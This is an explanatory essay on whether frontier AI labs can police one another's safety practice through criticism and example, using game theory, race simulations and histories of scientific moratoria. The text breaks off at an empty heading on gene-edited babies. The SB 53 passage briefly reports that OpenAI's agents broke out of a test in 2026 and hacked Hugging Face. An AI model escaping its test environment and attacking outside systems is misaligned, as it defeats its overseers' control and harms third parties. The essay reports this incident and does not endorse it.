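# Can rival AI labs enforce safety practice on one another through peer pressure?

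## What is peer pressure between AI labs, and when does it count as enforcement?

Peer pressure between AI labs is an attempt by one company or its employees to change how a rival handles safety, using criticism, example or conditional offers rather than legal force. It matters because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and no law dictates most of what they do to keep those systems safe. It is harder to say whether this pressure ever amounts to enforcement, because complaining about a rival takes little effort, and a rival that changes course after a complaint may have had other reasons.

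These companies are usually called frontier labs. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Sources from 2026 often refer to xAI as SpaceXAI, or just SpaceX, because it is now part of the rocket company.

### What the labs publish, and who makes them

Most arguments about a lab's safety practice concern two documents. A system card, which some labs call a model card, comes out with a new model and describes the tests the lab ran, the results and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and states which safeguards each threshold triggers. The lab tests new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the lab is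 supposed to have the required safeguards in place before it releases the model, or in some cases before it trains the model further.

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. They share a design, but some companies' policies lack parts of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in 2025. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), METR found capability thresholds, which are meant to trigger a policy's other measures, in nine of the twelve. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

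The labs' first safety commitments were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the promises announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In 2024 the frontier labs signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called on them to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their promises into law.

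California, New York and Illinois have since enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These rules still leave much to the companies. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But the developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

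The act also has gaps. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state held that the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, loss of control over a model is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other triggers are also narrow.

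Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The White House chose a milder measure, a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord sets no penalties, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it does not address how fast labs develop new models.

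That leaves plenty of room for safety norms, meaning practices that labs expect of one another although no enforced law requires them. A practice can stop being a norm in this sense when it becomes a legal requirement. Publishing a safety framework was a norm for the large American labs in 2024 and is now a legal duty in California.

### What peer pressure is not

Regulators can punish a lab that breaks the rules, and the parties to a contract can enforce it against one another in court. A rival lab ordinarily can do neither. If OpenAI breaks a promise it made to the public, for example, Anthropic can complain but cannot fine OpenAI.

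Peer pressure between labs most closely resembles self-regulation through a governing body. Examples include the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that observers generally rate the nuclear body as more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. Peer pressure in the plain sense has no inspector or disciplinary committee, so it depends on what critics can see for themselves and who is willing to listen to them.

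In practice, peer pressure can be hard to separate from legal enforcement. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large lab to break its own safety framework, so a researcher who publicly accuses a rival lab of doing so is in effect also alerting California's attorney general, the only official who can sue over it. If the rival then backs down, it does so partly because of the law.

### The forms it takes

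- Staff criticise a rival by name. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly faulted xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card.
- Executives do the same. In a podcast interview in early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek had done worse than any other his company had tested at withholding information about biological weapons.
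- A lab sets an example and hopes for matching, which is when a rival adopts a practice because another lab has adopted it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing safety and security concerns. Askell and colleagues, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, called this an experiment in responsible publication and pointed to a similar approach by the makers of another model, Grover.
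- A lab makes a conditional offer: we will if you will. OpenAI's Charter of 2018 states that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it.
- Rivals sign a joint letter. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
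- A lab tests a rival's model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published what they found.

These differ greatly in how much they require of a company. The 2023 statement required no specific action, so no company could fail to comply. Setting an example requires nothing of a rival and can send it business. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but the immediate effect of Anthropic's example was to create an opening for another supplier.

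### Four conditions for enforcement

Plenty of pressure is only talk. It enforces a norm when all of the following hold:

1. The rule is clear enough to break.
2. Somebody outside the lab can detect a breach.
3. The sanction costs the lab more than the breach gains it.
4. The lab changes its conduct, and the sanction plausibly caused the change.

"Take adequate precautions" is too vague to be a clear rule, unlike "publish a system card on the day of release". Askell and colleagues warn that where an agreement is vague, there may be no "bright line" between keeping it and breaking it. Some of the labs' own promises are vague in this way. When Anthropic revised its framework in early 2026, it said it would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rival alleging a breach would have to know what Anthropic believed about its lead. More generally,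 as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues, the labs define safety, evaluate themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

How easily a breach can be detected depends heavily on its type. Anyone can notice a missing document, but outsiders can't see when a lab skips a test. Labs can also change published text without much notice. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, lists an Anthropic revision that dropped a commitment about deleting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The accompanying post announced the end of hard unilateral commitments as a class but did not mention that one.

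The sanction is mostly reputational: customers, staff, investors or political goodwill that a lab loses because others have seen it break a norm. A little arithmetic shows how large the loss has to be. Call the gain from a breach *G*, the cost of the sanction *S*, and the probability that others notice and act *q*. A lab that cares only about money will keep the rule when

*q* × *S* > *G*.

Suppose that skipping a month of testing is worth $100 million to a lab in a close race, and that the lab has a one-in-four chance of being punished for it. To deter the lab, the sanction has to cost it more than $400 million. Many fines would also be too small. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which the state counts a developer as large. A scandal that loses a lab a few major customers could therefore easily cost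 it more than a legal penalty.

Labs care about more than money. Askell and colleagues treat profit-seeking as a worst case and stress that companies consist of people who care whether their products do harm. A lab might give way to criticism that carried no penalty because the critic was right. That would be a good outcome, but it is persuasion, and does not show that rivals can punish a lab they have failed to persuade.

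### Did the pressure cause the change?

Most claims about peer pressure skip this condition. When a lab changes its behavior after rivals object, the objections seem to have caused the change.

Timing is the first check, but it is a weak one. The change has to come after the criticism, and it is stronger evidence that the criticism caused it if it comes quickly and departs from what the lab had already planned. If the lab's own framework already required the step, the critics may at most have sped it up.

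What looks like peer pressure may have another explanation, most commonly the law. SB 53 was before California's legislature for much of 2025. A lab that published a framework in those months may have been answering its critics, preparing for the statute, or hoping to make it look unnecessary. The White House accord will make causes hard to tell apart in the same way. Its signatories have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If one lab names its auditor in mid-December and a second follows a week later, that will look like matching, but the deadline will be the better explanation.

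Incidents can also cause changes that look like the result of peer pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came after OpenAI's own models had hacked another company, which seems enough to explain it, even though competitors had been urging the industry to be more cautious for years. Customers can also prompt such changes. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon, which gave every other lab a commercial reason to look principled, regardless of what its rivals were saying.

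The most useful way to check whether criticism changed a lab's behavior is to compare it with similar labs that faced none. If only the criticized lab changed, that is decent evidence that the criticism worked. If they all changed at once, a shared cause is more likely, and any account of the 2026 training pauses has to consider that possibility. The lab's own explanation is of limited help, since few companies like to admit that a competitor pushed them. The record is also likely to understate peer pressure where it works best, because a lab that keeps a norm for fear of criticism produces no breach, dispute or change of course.

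Finally, peer pressure can produce formal compliance, such as a published document or a contract with an auditor, without producing safer conduct, such as more thorough testing, a protection that works, or a decision to hold a model back. An assessment cited in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) found that none of the published model reports it covered met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological risks. The accord's audit pledge has the same weakness, because it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A lab criticized for a missing system card can end the embarrassment by posting one. To show that the criticism made the model safer, someone would need to find a test the lab would not otherwise have run or a release it would not otherwise have delayed.

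## Why would a lab criticise a rival, and why would the rival give way?

A frontier lab that skips a safety test can release its model sooner and gain an advantage over its rivals. That gives the rivals a reason to complain, but also a reason to skip the test themselves. What they do depends partly on how each lab would behave if it could count on the others to be careful. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two standard models of this situation.

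Both models have two labs that each choose between caution and haste. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush, although both would be better off if both were careful. In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, a lab does best by being careful as long as its rival is careful too, and it rushes only because it fears being left behind. These invented payoffs show the difference:

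| This lab | Its rival | This lab's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | This lab's payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 3 | 3 |
| careful | rushes | 0 | 0 |
| rushes | careful | 4 | 2 |
| rushes | rushes | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in the payoff to a lab that rushes while its rival is careful. If criticism lowers that payoff by 2, it turns the first game into the second. That helps, but in the assurance game a lab should still be careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. At even odds, being careful and rushing both have an expected payoff of 1.5.

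### What the labs say they would do

Most of the labs' public statements describe an assurance game, in which each lab would slow down if it were confident the others would too. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Semafor reported that Dario Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind have said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing, the labs' word for deliberately slowing development, is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

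Slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a lab in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so that risk doesn't establish that the labs are in a classic prisoner's dilemma, as Axios claimed. The games differ in whether a lab would still rush if it were sure that its rivals had slowed. On this point, Anthropic is more pessimistic in its essay than its offer suggests. It warns that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. Together, the offer and the warning describe an assurance game when labs can check on one another and a prisoner's dilemma when they can't. That would explain why Anthropic asked again in September for a pacing mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective" (Fortune, 2026).

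All of this is weak evidence of what the labs would do. In either game a lab gains when its rivals slow down, so a lab that intended to keep racing would have the same reason to say "we will if you will". One lab that is determined to race can also keep the others from slowing down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a pause "zero chance" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, because he thought Elon Musk would never slow down. If the other labs believe that about Musk, they have reason to rush even if they would all prefer caution.

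### What tips a lab toward caution

Write *p* for the probability, in a lab's own estimate, that its rival will be careful, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the four payoffs in the order of the table. Caution is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality. Cooperation is more likely when labs trust each other more (*p* is higher), when they gain more from shared caution (*a*), when a lab loses less by being the only careful one (*b*), when a lab gains less by being the only one to rush (*c*), and when everyone loses more if all labs rush (*d*).

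Criticism mainly works by lowering *c*, but it can also do harm by lowering *p*. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that sees a rival losing trust in it should trust that rival less in return. A lab that attacks every lapse may make haste less profitable but also convince its rivals that nobody will reciprocate their caution, so forgiving some lapses can be good strategy.

A close race also makes cooperation harder, because a small betrayal may be enough to take the lead. Repeated dealings make it easier, since a lab that cheats can expect retaliation, and this can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of an assurance game. But very fast progress would remove this deterrent, because only one round might matter. Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always worth much. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and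 in many industries they have done better as a result.

### Who pays for speaking up?

Even if every lab wants the others to be careful, somebody has to complain when one isn't. Suppose a lab gains 10 by cutting a corner and loses 30 if someone exposes it. The lab is deterred only if the chance of exposure is above one third. To expose a breach, someone has to notice it and then say so. If outsiders notice half of all breaches, they have to speak up about more than two thirds of those to deter the lab.

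The burdens of criticising a rival include staff time, legal review, possible retaliation and closer scrutiny of the critic's own record. Suppose the critic loses 4 units this way, and a successful complaint restrains the offender, which is worth 1.5 units to each of the four other labs, including the critic. The four labs' combined gain of 6 exceeds the loss of 4. But the critic bears the whole loss and gains only 1.5, so each lab waits for another to complain and none does. This is called second-order free-riding, which means leaving others to punish a rule-breaker while sharing the benefit.

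The four labs could make a joint complaint and share the burden. If each bore 1, every lab would be 0.5 better off. But any one of them would do better still by leaving the whole burden to the other three, and competitors who act together against another competitor have to consider antitrust law.

If someone does speak, the offender has already lost the 30, so the threat of losing it no longer has any force. The lab will change course only if that wins back more than the 10 it gives up. If customers and staff worth 12 would return, it gives way. If those who would return are worth only 8, it does better to endure the bad press. Critics who would never forgive a lab therefore have less influence over it once the story is out. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a good reputation for safety probably makes it easier to attract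 talented staff and customers, which a lab might hope to win back.

### Punishment in a simulated race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) studied whether competitors in a race can police one another when punishing a rival also sets back the punisher. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

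In their model, two developers compete in a race that lasts *W* rounds on average. In each round, a developer either plays safe, which costs *c* and gives a speed of 1, or plays unsafe, which costs nothing and gives a higher speed *s*. The two divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which the two share if they tie. If the winner has played unsafe throughout, there is a probability *p*ᵣ that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

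In the main simulations, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *W* is 100 and *B* is 10,000. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, two safe players each get 1 a round, and two unsafe players each get 2. When the players differ, the unsafe one gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. These payoffs hardly matter compared with the prize. Spread over the race, the prize is worth 50 a round to each of two safe players. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival finishes sooner and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 a round multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Two unsafe players each get 75 a round, multiplied by the same chance.

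At a disaster risk of 60%, rushing earns a lab 60 against a safe rival, more than the 50 it would get by matching the rival's caution. Rushing earns 30 against an unsafe rival, where caution would earn almost nothing. Each lab therefore does better by rushing whatever its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 70%, rushing against a safe rival earns only 45, less than caution would, and the race becomes an assurance game. Two labs that disagree about how dangerous their work is may therefore disagree about which game they are in. The more worried lab would hold back if its rival did, but the less worried lab would rush anyway.

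Han and colleagues find three outcomes, depending on the risk. For a speed of 1.5:

- Below a risk of about 0.33, fast and unsafe development is best for the players as a group, and they adopt it.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, the group would be better off safe, but the players drift into rushing.
- Above 0.78, they settle on safety without any outside pressure.

The general boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Pressure is needed only in the middle range, between these boundaries. That range includes the assurance game at 70%, because rushing is still the better choice there against a rival who is equally likely to rush or not.

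The model then adds punishers. A punisher always plays safe, and if its rival was unsafe in one round, it slows that rival down in the next, which also slows the punisher somewhat. Real examples of punishment mentioned by Han and colleagues are reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to collaborate.

Punishment that stops the offender completely works across the whole middle range, even if the punisher stops too. Weaker punishment works in part of that range. Suppose both players lose 1.125 of speed, which is three quarters of the offender's 1.5. By the paper's formula, punishers have an advantage over unsafe players once the risk passes about 0.56, while safe players who don't punish need a risk of 0.78. The offender takes about 260 rounds to finish instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less per round.

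Punishment does harm when the risk is low. If it burdens the punisher little and the offender heavily, it suppresses rapid development that would have benefited the group. Rewarding safe players with extra speed avoids this, although it usually reduces unsafe play less when the risk is intermediate. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards while a technology's risk is unknown, and sanctions once the risk is clearly high.

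Punishers don't keep control for good, either. While everyone is safe, they have nobody to punish, so they get the same payoff as safe players who don't punish, and their numbers can dwindle by chance. Unsafe players then spread until punishers return and drive them out. The safe players who don't punish free-ride on those who do, much as the four silent labs hoped to free-ride on a critic.

The model overstates the power of peer pressure in one way, because it assumes that punishers slow the offender automatically. In practice, a critical post slows a lab only if other people act on it. The model may be too pessimistic in another way. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), finds that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, whereas real labs can also share safety benchmarks or test AI systems together.

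Real people do not behave quite as the theory suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs at speeds of 1 and 1.5. The round payoffs were the same as in the 2021 simulations, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reuses them in races between language models. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

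The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the other player in the previous round. Players also tended to rush when behind and ease off when ahead. These results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their planned tests had failed, and pairs of volunteers differ greatly from companies. If labs behave similarly, though, criticism will have least effect on a lab that is behind, and a visible lapse by one lab will make lapses by others more likely.

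### The critic with something to sell

Commercial rivalry can give one of the four silent labs a reason to speak. Suppose that by criticising the offender, one of them would also win customers worth 3 from it. Its net gain from speaking is now 1.5 + 3 − 4 = 0.5, so it speaks. But a false charge, if people believed it, would also hold the rival back and win the critic the same customers, so the critic would gain the same 0.5 and have the same motive to make it.

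An audience that understands this learns little from a lab accusing its competitor, and will give the accusation less weight. If that cuts the value of the customers only slightly, from 3 to just under 2.5, the critic loses by speaking and goes quiet again, even when the accusation is true.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model the audience directly. Users decide whether to adopt a developer's product, and some rely on commentators who label developers safe or unsafe. A careful commentator is right with probability *q* but costs users something. A lazy one is free and right half the time. If every user follows careful commentators, the payoffs imply that safety is worth a developer's while only if

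cost of safety < (2*q* − 1) × value of being adopted.

If commentators are 90% accurate, safety can cost up to 80% of what adoption is worth. The limit falls to 20% at 60% accuracy and to zero at 50%. A rival that would make the same accusation whether or not it was true gives users no information, just like a commentator with 50% accuracy.

In the simulations, safe development collapsed when commentators were too unreliable, or when good information or safety cost too much. Users also have an incentive to free-ride. Once nearly all developers are safe, a user does better by trusting them all than by paying for careful reporting, and that makes cutting corners profitable again. Commentators also need a reason to be accurate. In a related model from *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators gained too little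 reputation from being right.

Critics already question the motives of labs that call for caution. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for the option of a pause only days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that when lab employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, some critics saw established companies trying to shut out newcomers, though the article described this as a charge, not a proven motive. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." In an assurance game, stopping alone is the worst outcome for a lab, so his reply misses the point, but it is a natural response to a company that profits from the race it warns about.

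A self-interested critic can overcome people's distrust by pointing to something they can check, such as a missing system card. Claims about what happened inside a rival's lab depend far more on the critic's own credibility.

### When one lab's accident hurts them all

Besides gaining from a rival's setback, the critic may have something to lose if the rival cuts corners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's reputation, a reference to the American nuclear plant whose partial meltdown in 1979 turned many people against nuclear power. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, treats shared reputation as a collective action problem because each lab bears only part of the harm that its own accident would cause.

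Labs have a reason to police one another because they share a reputation. Suppose, again for illustration, that every lab would lose 40 from a serious accident, through lost customers and hurried legislation, and that one lab's skipped test raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. Each of the others then loses 4 on average. If a complaint would get the test done, a critic gains that 4 plus the 1.5 from the earlier example. The total of 5.5 is more than the critic loses by speaking, even if no customers switch labs. American nuclear operators had this kind of motive when they set up a system of peer review after Three Mile Island.

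A lab that criticises a rival to prevent an accident also has less reason to lie than one trying to win customers, since a false charge can win business but can't prevent an accident. The motive to prevent accidents is weaker, however, if customers can tell labs apart, because a lab with a good reputation for safety might gain business after a competitor's accident.

Yet shared reputation also encourages silence. A lab that publicly calls a rival's model dangerous reminds customers and legislators that its own models might be dangerous too. If the resulting loss of confidence reduces the critic's gain by 3, from 5.5 to 2.5, speaking is no longer worthwhile. The critic may then prefer to complain to the rival in private. That avoids alarming the public, but it also keeps the rival's customers, staff and investors from finding out, so the rival has little to fear from them unless it believes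 the critic will eventually go public.

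## How well have scientists enforced safety norms on one another?

Scientists compete much as AI labs do, though more for credit than for customers. They have also tried several times to hold one another back from dangerous work that no law clearly forbade. The best-known attempts concerned nuclear fission, gene splicing, bird flu and gene-edited babies. Colleagues objected in every case, but their success depended a good deal on whether anyone controlled something the researcher needed, such as a grant or publication in a journal.

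### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved there to escape the coming war, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and possibly a bomb might follow. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters, cables and interviews.

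On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the only serious competitor to Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University. Szilard weakened his appeal for secrecy by saying he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. When weeks passed without one, the French assumed he had given up. Fermi wrote to Paris two days after Szilard and mentioned that he was working on fission, but didn't bring up secrecy. Joliot-Curie therefore had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if the French waited. In March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

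By then Szilard's friends were organizing a proper scheme. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to abide by the majority view, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf cabled the terms to Paris. Groups would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. A rival group in Washington and leading British physicists promised to take part. Niels Bohr doubted that important results could stay secret but went along.

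Joliot-Curie's final answer was "my opinion is to publish now". He believed in open science, he thought copies would reach Germany anyway, and an inaccurate American news release had convinced his group that the key result was already out. But much of his reasoning was that of a player in an assurance game who doubts that the others will cooperate. He could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees with marginal positions at Columbia supported. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power.

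Szilard thought Columbia could use its silence as a sanction. The Americans would know Joliot-Curie's results while he would not know theirs, so he would have to agree to withhold his own. Columbia gave up within days and released its papers, so the sanction was never tested. The next French paper, in April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

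Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and Fermi's superior at Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in one. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published a step toward making plutonium, not having noticed the connection with bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had just become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, wrote to the editors of scientific journals and proposed that his committee see every fission paper before publication. The committee would clear the harmless papers and circulate the others privately. It expected to publish those eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit.

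The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. The rule was clear, and any violation would have been public. Physicists who disagreed had little reason to defy the committee, because the journals would not print their papers if they did, and the submission date protected their claim to priority if they complied.

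The war probably did as much as the journal editors to get physicists to comply. France was collapsing that month, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. French and British physicists had also stopped publishing on fission once their countries were at war, so Breit never had to persuade anyone who refused, as Joliot-Curie had. His committee shows that journals can hold a willing community to a rule, but it is not evidence that they could have brought in the one group that refused.

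### Gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. His student described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment. This is a very simple case of peer pressure, although Berg had already been discussing his worries about the risks with a friend, the biochemist Maxine Singer.

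By 1974, biologists could routinely join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some feared that harmless bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or the ability to cause cancer. That July, a committee chaired by Berg published a letter asking other scientists to voluntarily pause certain experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and concluded that the work could resume under strict rules.

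Many scientists resented the recombinant DNA moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that it was "universally observed". They had helped to organise it, so they are not neutral witnesses. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history he wrote for a US bioethics commission, also knew of no violations. He thinks scientists complied at first because they took the danger seriously, and later because they understood that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. The moratorium was also brief, and he suggests that researchers, like racing drivers under a caution flag, will accept a short restriction much more readily than a permanent one.

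After Asilomar, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA research, took charge of the safety rules. It adopted the conference's draft as interim rules on the day the meeting ended and issued full guidelines in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists followed them out of professional obligation and for fear of losing NIH money. As the HHS Departmental Appeals Board noted in *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982), the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH support for such work, so a researcher at a large university could not avoid them by finding another sponsor for one project.

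Cook-Deegan describes three cases that tested these rules:

- At the University of California, San Francisco, in early 1977, a young researcher cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The breach was initially a misunderstanding. After his superior spoke to NIH, he destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning any of this, and it became public only in September, when a reporter for *Science* wrote about it. Investigators took no further action.
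- At Harvard, an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for the experiments of Charles Thomas, an outspoken critic of the rules. NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators eventually concluded that he had never broken the safety rules.
- In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, in deliberate violation of the guidelines and of the rules on human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the report on his misconduct to new applications for NIH funding.

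Cline's punishment is the clearest example of a reputational sanction in this history, and it hurt him because the people who thought less of him also decided on his grants. In the San Francisco case, colleagues in a competitive field knew about a breach for half a year, but it was a journalist who exposed it. That should lower confidence in the claim that nobody broke the earlier moratorium, when there were no records to check and no agency to check them.

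The threat of legislation also gave scientists who wanted to avoid it a reason to follow the guidelines, whatever their peers thought. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Accounts differ on why private companies complied. Cook-Deegan writes that they followed the guidelines voluntarily, whereas the National Library of Medicine says federal agencies used their regulatory powers to make them comply.

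### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for humans in flu research. That December the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to withhold the details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

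A month later, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced a 60-day halt to some of their work in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*. The 39 signatories, who included both of the groups that had caused the alarm, promised not to do research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The terms were clear enough that a violation could be identified, but there was no inspector and no penalty. The signatories had written the rule themselves and could decide when it ended.

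During the year-long pause, both journals published the disputed papers in full after the government's advisers changed their minds. In January 2013 forty scientists declared the moratorium over, saying that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Critics had no way to prolong it. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits.

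Kawaoka and Fouchier signed the same promise to pause their research and ended it on the same day, but the work that depended on NIH funding stayed paused. NIH had paid for both groups' original experiments and was still drafting its conditions for further funding, so Kawaoka could not restart. Fouchier could restart the part of his work that had other sponsors, and told reporters he would do so within weeks. This is close to a natural experiment, because the promise ended for both scientists at once and only the work with other funding resumed.

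*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a dispute among scientists in 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories. One group demanded that colleagues curtail experiments that might make viruses more dangerous until someone had measured the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential. Neither side persuaded the other. The White House settled the matter temporarily by suspending federal funding for such research on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. But Epstein notes that American policies since then have applied only to research that the government pays for.

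### Gene-edited babies

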